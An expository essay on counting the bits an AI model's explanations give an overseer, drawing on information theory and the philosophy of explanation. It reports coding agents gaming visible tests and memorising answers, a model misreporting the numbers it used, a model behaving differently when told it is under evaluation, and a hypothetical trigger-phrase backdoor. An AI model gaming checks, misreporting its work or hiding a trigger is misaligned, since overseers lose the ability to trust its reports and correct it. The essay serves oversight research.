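# How many bits an explanation gives an overseer about a model's behaviour

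## What does it mean for an explanation to carry bits about a model's behaviour?

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an account of why the model produced some output, or of how it will act in some situation. Developers, auditors and other AI systems read explanations to anticipate what the model will do and to notice when it does something it should not. An explanation carries bits about the model's behaviour if it makes the reader less uncertain about that behaviour, and the number of bits measures the reduction in uncertainty. The bit is a unit from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that began with Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Learning how a fair coin landed removes one bit of uncertainty.

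The target model is the model whose behaviour is being explained. The overseer is the person or AI system that reads the explanation in order to judge or restrain the target model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) lists several forms of explanation: scores for how much each part of an input mattered, rules, examples of similar cases, simpler stand-in models, and summaries of the model's internal computations. Language models can also explain their behaviour in their own words, either by giving a reason afterwards or through a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer.

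### A coding agent and its tests

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise programs with little human help, are an everyday example. A developer describes what a program should do and supplies some tests, which the agent can see. The agent may solve the task, or it may write code that gives the right answers on those tests and on little else. If it is asked for a function that returns the nth prime number and shown tests for the third and the tenth, it could pass both with a function that returns 5 when given 3, 29 when given 10, and nonsense otherwise.

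Agents do behave like this. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents thirty programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads a data format to the core of an operating system. The visible tests covered each feature separately, while held-out tests, hidden from the agents, combined the same features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Held-out scores were lower, and on the largest tasks the gap reached 100 percentage points, meaning that an agent passed every visible test and no held-out one. One agent delivered a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but part of it may be plain bad engineering, since some of the failing programs had features that worked alone and broke together. They also note that agents now write more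 code than any developer can review, so the visible tests are often the only check left, which is why an explanation might matter here.

A smaller version of the case, with short Python problems, two visible tests and a third held out, comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Their notation, slightly widened, serves for any explanation:

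- X is what the overseer already sees, such as the task description and the visible tests.
- Z is the explanation.
- O is the target model's output or decision, here the code.
- Y is the label "misbehaved or not", here whether the agent fitted its code to the visible tests.

### Entropy, mutual information and log loss

An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains the logarithm in terms of halving, where a reader gains one bit each time they rule out half of the remaining probability. Rarer outcomes therefore carry more bits. If an agent cheats on 5% of tasks, learning that it cheated on a particular task gives 4.32 bits, and learning that it was honest gives 0.07.

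Entropy is the average of these values, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) · log₂(1/p(y))

The entropy of Y measures how uncertain someone is about Y when they know only the probabilities of its outcomes. It is also the minimum average number of binary digits per outcome needed to record what happened, and encoding many outcomes together brings the average close to that minimum. For a yes-or-no event, where p is the probability of "yes", the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

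Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once the reader has Z:

H(Y|Z) = Σ p(y,z) · log₂(1/p(y|z))

The sum runs over every pairing of a label with an explanation. Mutual information is the average fall in uncertainty from one state to the other:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

*A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains conditional entropy and mutual information using a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, on a noisy line. Conditional entropy is the information in Alice's message that Bob still lacks after listening, and mutual information is what he has gained. Mutual information is never negative, and it cannot exceed H(Y), because H(Y) is all the uncertainty there was to remove.

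An overseer seldom starts from nothing, though. The task description and the visible tests are already on the screen, and an explanation that repeats them is no help. Conditional mutual information counts only what is new beyond X:

I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

This is the number of bits that the explanation adds, on average, to what the overseer could already infer about misbehaviour.

All of these quantities rest on the true probabilities, which an actual reader has to estimate. Log loss scores the estimates. If a predictor gave probability q to the thing that then happened, the loss is

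log loss = −log₂ q

which is zero for a correct prediction made with certainty and grows without limit as q approaches zero. A predictor with the right probabilities has an average log loss equal to the conditional entropy. Any other predictor does worse. So an experimenter who wants to know how many bits a reader really obtains from an explanation can measure the reader's average log loss without it and then with it, and subtract.

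### The example in numbers

Suppose that the agent cheats on 5% of tasks, and that nothing in X helps to tell which ones: the agent always passes the visible tests, and the task descriptions give no hint. Before any explanation, the overseer's uncertainty is

H(Y|X) = 0.05 × 4.322 + 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.286 bits per task.

Pinkard and Waller note that "bit" can mean either a unit of information or a binary digit (0 or 1), and that a binary digit can hold less than one bit of information, as a litre bottle can hold half a litre. For example, a well-compressed list of which tasks out of a thousand involved cheating takes about 286 binary digits, an average of 0.286 per task.

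Now the overseer reads the agent's explanations. One in ten contains a suspicious remark, such as that the function "only needs to handle the listed cases". The agent cheated on 40% of the tasks with such a remark and 1.1% of the rest, which is consistent with the overall rate of 5% (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.011 ≈ 0.05). Nothing else in the explanations helps predict cheating.

After a remark the overseer is close to maximally unsure, at 0.971 bits, because 40% is not far from a coin toss. Without a remark only 0.088 bits remain. The average over both groups is

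H(Y|X,Z) = 0.10 × 0.971 + 0.90 × 0.088 = 0.176 bits per task,

and so the explanation carries

I(Y;Z|X) = 0.286 − 0.176 = 0.110 bits per task,

a little over a third of the uncertainty that there was to remove.

We can get the same total from the four possible outcomes of a task. The last column shows the fall in log loss, which is negative where the explanation made the overseer's predictions worse.

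| Explanation | Agent | Share of tasks | Probability the overseer gave to what happened, before and after reading | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark | Cheated | 0.04 | 5%, then 40% | +3.000 |
| Remark | Honest | 0.06 | 95%, then 60% | −0.663 |
| No remark | Cheated | 0.01 | 5%, then 1.1% | −2.170 |
| No remark | Honest | 0.89 | 95%, then 98.9% | +0.058 |

The gains and losses, weighted by each case's share of tasks, add up to 0.110. Most of the gain comes from the 4% of tasks where the agent cheated and its explanation contained the remark. In the 1% where the agent cheated and the remark was missing, the explanation made the overseer think cheating was less likely.

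The full text carries at least 0.110 bits, and it would carry more if the explanations contained other clues. This minimum follows from the data processing inequality, which *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) includes among its elementary definitions. Under this inequality, nothing a reader computes from a message can carry more information about the world than the message itself.

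The 5% is an illustration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives measured rates for a related offence, fetching answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. In training on coding tasks, an AI judge flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model. Attempts that earned a reward were far rarer, at 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. These rates limit how many bits an explanation can carry, because it can't remove more uncertainty than the overseer started with. For attempts, that uncertainty is between 0.72 and 0.86 bits per episode. For rewarded cheating at 0.06%, it is 0.007 bits, which is all the model's explanations would carry even if it confessed every time and never confessed falsely.

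### What the count depends on

The 0.110 bits are about Y, the label. An overseer could instead want to predict O, the code itself, and the number would then be different. Suppose the agent's explanation reveals whether it will write a loop or a recursive function, that each is equally likely, and that honest and cheating solutions use them equally often. The explanation then carries at least one whole bit about the output and none about misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues prove the general relation for any label that depends only on the output and the prompt:

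I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y)

The bits an explanation carries about a model's output divide into bits about misbehaviour and bits about everything else in the output. An explanation can therefore carry many bits about the output but none about misbehaviour, which is what an overseer checking for cheating cares about. If it carries no bits about the output, it carries none about misbehaviour either.

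An explanation can carry a different number of bits about the current output than about what the model will do on other inputs. Suppose the explanation is a rule that the agent hard-codes its answers whenever the visible tests appear to be the only ones. The rule adds nothing about a task where the overseer has already caught the agent hard-coding, but it could add a lot about the next fifty tasks. A chain of thought that contains a draft of the final code carries many bits about that output and perhaps none about the next. Simulation tests, in which a predictor reads an explanation and guesses the target model's answers to new questions, measure the bits an explanation carries about other inputs.

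The count also depends on what X already contains. Many explanation methods compute Z from the model's input and its prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reader who has both gains nothing from Z, because Z contains no information beyond what is in them. This result only partly applies to a chain of thought, because the model generates it with some randomness and the prompt alone does not determine it. But in the set-up of Anwar and colleagues, Y depends only on X and O, so the chain of thought adds nothing for an overseer who has the code and can work out from it whether the agent cheated. It does give bits to an overseer who must judge before the code exists, or who has more code than anyone can read.

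Even one sentence in X can greatly change how uncertain an overseer is about the behaviour before reading any explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, in an environment built to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The test was small and peralice calls it tentative, but taken at face value, the added line cuts the uncertainty about whether the model takes the shortcut from 0.92 bits per run to 0.37.

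The number of bits the same explanation gives also depends on how the overseer interprets it. The overseer in the worked example knew that a suspicious remark means a 40% chance of cheating. If another overseer put the chance at 90%, with everything else unchanged, their average log loss would be 0.285 bits, compared with 0.286 for not reading the explanations at all, so they would gain almost nothing from reading. At 95%, the loss would rise to 0.342 bits, and the overseer would predict better by ignoring the explanations.

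Something similar happened to peralice on a wider set of tempting tasks, where Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs. When peralice first skimmed the flagged runs, the model's account of its work was so plausible that peralice suspected the automatic graders had flagged them by mistake. A closer look showed that the numbers the model reported using were not the ones in its code.

Real readers can also get more from an explanation than an ideal reader would. The proof by Guo and colleagues assumes a reader who extracts everything that the input and the prediction contain, which no person does with a chest X-ray or ten thousand lines of code. The note "look at line 400" gives the ideal reader zero bits, but it may be very informative for a developer with twenty minutes. A count computed for the ideal reader can therefore be too high or too low for a real overseer.

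Guo and colleagues would value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision, such as whether a doctor orders a biopsy. Bits measure how much an explanation improves prediction, regardless of how the prediction is used. An overseer has to decide whether to accept the code, inspect it or reject it, and a better prediction may not change that choice. This leaves open whether overseers should value explanations in bits, and whether explanations that carry more bits help them catch more misbehaviour.

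## Why judge an explanation by what it lets an overseer predict?

When we score explanations in bits, an explanation is good to the extent that it improves prediction, but people value explanations for other reasons too. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities. An explanation is plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to people. It is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's output. It has utility if it helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

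An explanation can be plausible, faithful or useful without being all three. Claude Fable 5.2's account of its own work, which at first led peralice to suspect that the graders were wrong, was plausible but not faithful. A printout of every number inside a network as it computes an answer would be faithful, but almost nobody could use it. A colleague's mistaken guess about why an agent failed is not faithful, but it may still be useful if it leads a developer to the right line of code.

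Strictly speaking, helping a reader predict a model is a form of utility, where the reader's goal is to anticipate the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) also use prediction to test faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Suppose a model judges that one patient has heart disease and that another, identical except for age, does not. Age influenced the model's answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

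### The case for the predictive standard

A plausible explanation may not help an overseer predict what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model went straight on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model swerved. They took only one answer per question, so the reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

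Checking directly whether an explanation is faithful would require comparing the stated reason with the true one. Developers can read every number in a network they own, but the numbers aren't labelled as reasons, and Mayne and colleagues assume that the true explanation can't be observed in practice. Other researchers have got round this by planting a reason. They add a hint to a question, check that it changes the model's answer, and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. This works only when the hint changes the answer, which it seldom does with newer models.

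Predictions are much easier to score than the truth of an explanation. A predictor sees a question and the target model's answer, guesses the model's answer to a related question, and then guesses again after reading the explanation. The model's actual answer shows whether each guess was right, so nobody needs to know the true reason. A fluent but false explanation gets no credit unless it improves the guesses. Mayne and colleagues tested eighteen models, and each model's explanations improved the guesses on average.

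The related questions have to be close to the original. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work, in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. If a predictor is then asked whether the model will think a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, it mostly has to guess how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, and it could guess wrong even if the explanation were perfectly faithful.

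A faithful explanation should help an overseer predict the model's behaviour, but something that helps with prediction need not be faithful, or even be an explanation. Philosophers of science argued about this gap between prediction and explanation long before language models existed.

### Barometers, flagpoles and Greeno's bits

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. In both, a statement describing an event follows deductively from general laws and particular conditions. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury briefly drops before it rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that the water is hot. The laws are that heat expands both materials, mercury more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly.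 The tube warms and expands first, so the mercury drops, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass, so it rises. This derivation is an explanation if given after the event and a prediction if given beforehand, a difference they considered only pragmatic.

Judging an explanation by what it lets an overseer predict is a demanding standard. Hempel and Oppenheim regard "the car turned over because a tyre blew out" as incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blown tyre alone. An agent's remark that it hard-coded its answers "because the task was difficult" is incomplete in the same way, unless the overseer can also learn how difficult a task must be before the agent hard-codes its answers.

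In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon splits the thesis into two claims: that every explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every prediction could serve as an explanation. The second has well-known counterexamples. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading predicts a storm but does not explain it, since falling atmospheric pressure causes both. An observer can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Mariners could predict the tides from the moon long before Newton explained the connection. By 1965, Hempel himself regarded the second claim as an open question.

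The first claim is harder to defend when explanations involve probabilities. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people who were not treated, and only in about a quarter of them. Untreated syphilis explains a case of paresis, yet the best guess about any one patient with untreated syphilis is that they will not develop paresis.

Log loss handles this case better than counting correct guesses. A predictor who must answer yes or no will answer no with or without the diagnosis, so the diagnosis appears worthless. If the predictor states a probability instead, the diagnosis raises it from nearly zero to 25%, which changes the log loss. Experiments that count correct guesses, as Mayne and colleagues do, can therefore miss information that would show up in a measurement in bits.

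Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, argued more generally that the facts in an explanation must be relevant, in that they change the probability of the event. An argument might say that a sample of table salt dissolves in water because it has had a spell cast on it and all such salt dissolves. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the spell is irrelevant because salt dissolves anyway. Similarly, a man who takes his wife's birth control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills make no difference. Conditional mutual information meets Salmon's requirement, since the spell adds zero bits if the overseer already knows that the sample is salt.

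James Greeno proposed measuring the strength of an explanation in these terms. In Shalizi's *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, the measure is given as the mutual information I(Y;Z), where Y is the event and Z is the factors offered to explain it. Greeno applied it to whole theories. According to the abstract of his *Evaluation of statistical hypotheses using information transmitted* (1970), a theory's overall explanatory power is less problematic to assess than its explanation of any single occurrence. An overseer's bit count is an average over many tasks for much the same reason, since a good explanation can still mislead on a particular task.

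The average number of bits depends on how common the explanatory factors are, which has little to do with how well they explain. Suppose that 10% of a population has untreated syphilis and that a quarter of those people develop paresis. Knowing who has the disease then gives 0.088 bits per person about who will develop paresis. If only 1% has it, the figure falls to 0.017 bits, even though the disease causes paresis in the same way and at the same rate.

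Richard Jeffrey, writing in the same volume as Salmon and Greeno, argued that the right explanation of a particular run of heads and tails may be simply that someone tossed a fair coin. Shalizi points out that Greeno's measure would give this explanation a strength of zero, even though no stronger explanation is possible. Similarly, if a model picks between two answers at random, knowing this does not help an overseer predict its next answer, but it does let the overseer stop looking for a pattern.

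*Explanation and Relevance* (Salmon, 1970), a symposium reply to a companion paper of Greeno's, was friendly to that paper and mainly contrasted Greeno's work with the view of explanation that Hempel had made dominant. Both Salmon and Greeno thought that relevance is what counts. But the barometer is a counterexample to relevance as well as to prediction, because its reading is statistically relevant to the storm and carries many bits about it without explaining it. Salmon's later work put causes at the centre, above all in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wesley Salmon* describes as the apex of his work on explanation.

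The barometer counterexample is less of a problem for an overseer than it was for Hempel. Someone deciding whether to put to sea wants to know whether a storm is coming, and a reliable barometer is enough for that. An overseer deciding whether to accept some code could use any reliable sign of cheating, whether or not it explains the cheating. Bits measure how good the sign is, but calling it an explanation is a further claim.

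### The lookup table

The gap between predicting and explaining is widest with a lookup table. Suppose an overseer receives a list of every output the target model will ever produce. The list explains none of those outputs, but it leaves no uncertainty about them, so it carries the maximum number of bits, H(O|X).

One reply is to subtract an explanation's length from the uncertainty it removes, with both measured in bits. In the worked example of the first section, the compressed list of which tasks out of a thousand involved cheating removes 286 bits of uncertainty and takes 286 bits to state, so the net gain is zero. A short rule that predicted the same thousand outcomes would have a much larger net gain.

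The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, has developed a version of this reply. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* scores an explanation by adding two quantities, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts how many things about the system had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to hold. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation. The method assumes there is no structure in whatever the explanation doesn't cover, much as a mathematician with no other information would guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros.

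ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The question is why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs when its wiring looks random.

With no explanation, each output is a coin toss, and 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise.

A reader might then notice that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits.

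The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Among the wires that carry the original inputs, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate. Among the later wires, either both have one or neither does. Stating this pattern takes one bit for each of the 15 pairs. The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, but if the AND and OR gates are assumed to be random, this tendency weakens by half with each layer. By the final gate the correlation is only −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.781. This saves barely enough bits to offset the 15 used to state the pattern.

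The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so describing this pattern takes seven bits. De Morgan's laws state that "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B". By these laws, the bottom half is now the exact negation of the top half. The final gate therefore computes "something or its opposite", which is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

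| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| A list of all 256 outputs | 256 | 0 | 256 |

The last row is not in ARC's example, but the same rule implies that the lookup table does exactly as well as no explanation. ARC still considers a lookup table good enough if a network has memorised some unconnected facts and no explanation has a lower total.

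### What the charge for length leaves unsettled

The number of bits in an explanation depends on the language used to state it. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit because ARC considers only AND and OR gates and treats them as equally likely. If all sixteen possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four bits. This change probably wouldn't affect the ranking of explanations for such a small circuit, but for a large neural network there is no agreed list of parts from which to start counting.

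Penalising length does not rule out every explanation that predicts the output without explaining it, either. The sentence "the output is always TRUE" is very short and predicts all 256 outputs. It is absent from ARC's table only because an explanation there must derive the output from the circuit's gates. An overseer might be satisfied with the sentence if there were some way to know it was true. The 23-bit explanation has a practical advantage here, since anyone who checks the gates can be sure of the output without trying any inputs.

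Counting an explanation's length against it also suits rules better than messages. A rule's length is counted once, however many cases it applies to, whereas an agent writes a new explanation for each piece of code. In the worked example, recording whether each explanation contained a suspicious remark takes 0.469 bits per task, and the remark saved the overseer only 0.110 bits. On ARC's terms that is a loss, and no message can produce a gain, because a message can't carry more bits about something else than it takes to record the message. But the overseer spends reading time on the agent's remarks, not bits.

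Finally, a good explanation may be longer than the thing it explains. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC gives up the hope of explaining everything a network does in fewer numbers than the network contains. Its counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules take only about 200 bits to state, but a regularity in how the grid develops may depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, and explaining the regularity means describing the pattern. ARC still hopes that finding an explanation need not take more computation than finding and running the model, which it considers plausible but has not proved. If so, a computer could produce and check such explanations, though a person might not be able to follow them.

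### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

An explanation of one output can help with other inputs only if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave there. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, work out when this happens for methods that explain a single decision after the fact. The reader knows that the model is some function f from a set F, and has seen its output at a point x₀. The functions still in play are

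F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

An explanation then arrives, and the reader keeps only the functions that would have received the same one:

F_explain = { g in F_predict : the explanation of g at x₀ is the same as that of f }

Günther and colleagues call the explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, making F_explain smaller than F_predict. They call it informative if F_explain is also less complex. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best function in a set can match randomly assigned labels. If a set can match any labels, the reader can't use it to rule out any predictions.

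An "explanation" that just repeats the output is perfectly faithful, but these definitions exclude it because it rules out nothing.

A gradient explanation reports how steeply the output changes as each input feature changes. A reader who knows that the model is linear can work out the whole model from the gradient and one output. If the model might also have tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at x₀ is uninformative because it may reflect only a wiggle. It is also uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable. SHAP, a popular method that divides credit for an output among the input features, is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. A developer can fix this by vouching that the model is simple or by giving an explanation that holds throughout a region around x₀.

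Günther and colleagues conclude that a reader learns nothing tangible from these methods about models complex enough to need explaining. That follows if the reader treats every function in F as possible, but few overseers do. An overseer who thinks the model is unlikely to fluctuate wildly will shift their probabilities on seeing the gradient, and will gain bits if they are right about the fluctuations. The result shows that those bits come partly from the gradient and partly from the overseer's prior belief that the model is fairly smooth. The theorems cover models of tabular data and a handful of methods, so they do not directly apply to explanations that language models write. Still, a stated reason such as "the patient is over sixty" has the same weakness, because it helps an overseer predict the model's output for the next patient only if the model treats similar patients alike.

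### Causes, interventions and untested reasons

Besides watching models, overseers retrain them, edit their instructions and remove whatever seems to cause trouble. The barometer problem applies fully to these changes. In the worked example, the agent cheated on 1.1% of the tasks whose explanations lacked a suspicious remark. If a developer deletes every such remark after the agent has finished its code, none of the explanations will contain one, but the agent will still have cheated on 5% of all tasks.

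Shalizi finds the same gap in Salmon's formal account. Salmon was well aware that P(Y|X=x), the probability of Y when someone observes that X is x, differs from P(Y|do(X=x)), the probability of Y when someone sets X to x, but his formalism does not distinguish them. Mutual information doesn't distinguish them either when an experimenter computes it from observations alone. Later researchers rebuilt Salmon's approach using the second kind of probability, and Shalizi reports that it works almost as before. The rebuilt version usually omits some distinctions that matter for prediction, because they don't change the effects of an intervention.

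Tests can recover some of this by having the overseer also predict the effects of interventions. For example, changing only a patient's age in the model's input can reveal that age matters, but not what inside the model makes it matter or what the model would do after retraining.

An explanation gains no bits for including a reason that makes no difference to the model's behaviour on the tested inputs. For example, a coding agent might work honestly unless its instructions contain a certain phrase, in which case it plants a security flaw. On tests without the phrase, an explanation that mentions this condition is no better for predicting the agent's behaviour than one that omits it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee about the worst case. They also leave open whether explanations that are faithful when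 a model has no motive to mislead stay faithful when it has one.

The same applies to more ordinary reasons. GPT-5.2's stated principle of not taking active measures failed only because the researchers swapped the positions of the men and the women. If every dilemma had put four men straight ahead and four women to the side, a predictor who believed the principle could have been right every time.

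## How does prequential coding count the bits?

The overseer in the first section's worked example already knew that a suspicious remark meant a 40% chance of cheating. A real overseer has to learn this from past cases, and predicts less well until then. Prequential coding counts bits in a way that includes these worse early predictions. It also avoids a problem with ARC's penalty for length, which depends on the language used to state the explanation. Prequential coding doesn't require anyone to write down the rule the overseer has learned, so the count depends on the learner instead of the language.

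### Sending decisions to someone who has the inputs

Prequential coding comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest message conveying both the data and the model.

Suppose a target model has made n decisions. Alice and Bob both have the inputs x₁ … xₙ, but only Alice knows the decisions o₁ … oₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the two have agreed on a predictor p beforehand, the cost is the predictor's total log loss, plus at most one bit for the whole sequence:

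L = Σ −log₂ p(oᵢ|xᵢ)

Without a predictor, Alice can use a uniform code, which treats all K possible decisions as equally likely and uses log₂ K bits per decision. A yes-or-no decision takes one bit.

The difficulty is that a good predictor usually has to be trained on the decisions, and Bob doesn't have them. In a two-part code, Alice first sends the predictor's parameters θ and then the decisions:

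L(two-part) = L(θ) + Σ −log₂ p_θ(oᵢ|xᵢ)

She also has to choose how precisely to state each parameter, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, because an exact real number would take infinitely many digits. For neural networks the first term is far too large. A network with a million parameters at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to send, while the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, take only 166,000 bits with no learning.

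### The prequential code

In 1984 the statistician A. P. Dawid proposed judging statistical methods by how well they forecast each observation from the ones before it. He called the approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". Rissanen published a code built on the same idea that year. In its usual form, it works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a learner, including its training procedure and the seed for any random numbers, and divide the decisions into blocks.
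2. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code.
3. Both train the learner on that block. They get identical predictors because everything they used was identical.
4. Alice sends the next block using this predictor, at a cost equal to its log loss on the block.
5. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no decisions are left.

If the blocks end at decisions t₁, t₂, … t_S = n, and θₛ are the parameters learned from the first tₛ decisions, the total is

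L(preq) = t₁ log₂ K + Σₛ Σᵢ −log₂ p_θₛ(oᵢ|xᵢ)

where s runs from 1 to S − 1 and i runs over the block that follows tₛ. Alice never sends any parameters, since Bob rebuilds the predictor himself. The blocks are there to save computing time, and retraining after every single decision would give the original version of the code.

Memorising doesn't shorten this code, because the learner has to predict each decision before training on it. A large network can memorise randomly assigned labels perfectly, but *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) proves that no code is likely to compress them. The chance that a random sequence can be shortened by more than 11 bits is below one in a thousand, however long the sequence is.

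Plotting the log loss on each new decision against the number of decisions already sent gives a learning curve, and the area under it is the code length. A horizontal line at the final predictor's loss splits this area in two. The area below the line is the number of bits the decisions would have taken if Bob had had the final predictor from the start, and the area above it is the number of extra bits sent because the predictor was still learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the area above the line to estimate the description length of the final predictor, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) treats a closely related gap, called regret, as a penalty for the model's complexity.

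### Handwritten digits and probes

Blier and Ollivier compared codes for the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The uniform code took 199 kilobits, while the prequential code, using an eight-layer network, took 4.10 kilobits, about 2% as many.

Their main comparison was with the variational code, a refinement of the two-part code. Alice sends a probability distribution β over parameters instead of exact values, and pays less for parameters that need little precision. The cost is

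L(var) = KL(β‖α) + the average log loss of predictors drawn from β

where α is a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on earlier and KL measures, in bits, how far β departs from it. Researchers had long used this code for neural networks, and variational training minimises exactly this length. Yet the best result on MNIST was between 22 and 24 kilobits (the paper gives both figures). On CIFAR-10 it was 89.0 kilobits, against 45.3 for the prequential code. Blier and Ollivier left the reason as an open problem.

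In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) applied both codes to probing. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal representations. Researchers had mostly scored probes by accuracy, which can hide differences. On two layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes for part of speech were almost equally accurate, at 97.5% and 97.3%. But the prequential code took 96 kilobits for one layer and 115 for the other, so parts of speech were harder to learn from the latter. The variational code ranked the layers the same way, at 85 and 103 kilobits. Voita and Titov also used the codes to distinguish what a representation contains from what a probe has memorised. They note that the prequential code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on growing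 portions of the data.

### With and without explanations

To apply the code to explanations, an experimenter would run it twice on the same decisions. In one run the overseer predicts each decision from X alone, and in the other from X and the explanation Z. The explanations are worth the difference:

saving = L(o|x) − L(o|x,z)

Blier and Ollivier's definition allows any strategy for predicting the next outcome from the earlier ones, so the overseer doesn't have to be a neural network. A person could state a probability before each of the target model's decisions and then find out what the model did. A language model could do the same with the earlier cases in its prompt.

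Take 100 yes-or-no decisions in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block costs 10 bits with or without explanations, because the overseer has not yet learned anything. After that, the average losses might be as follows:

| Block | Loss without explanations | Bits | Loss with explanations | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 decisions | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Next 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Last 60 | 0.7 | 42 | 0.4 | 24 |
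| All 100 | | 79 | | 52 |

The explanations save 27 bits, or 0.27 bits per decision.

The learning curve separates the bits the final predictor would need for all the data from the extra bits needed while the overseer is still learning. If we take the loss on the last block as the final predictor's loss, the 79 bits needed without explanations split into 70 for the final predictor and 9 for learning. With explanations, the total is 52 bits, with 40 for the final predictor and 12 for learning. The explanations therefore saved 27 bits overall, because better predictions saved 30 bits but learning to use the explanations took 3 more.

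The experimenter's choice of blocks also affects the count. With the same overseer and the same explanations, if the first block had contained 40 decisions instead of 10, the totals would have been 82 and 64 bits, a saving of only 18 bits.

No published experiment seems to have made this comparison with real overseers, human or AI, although several have come close.

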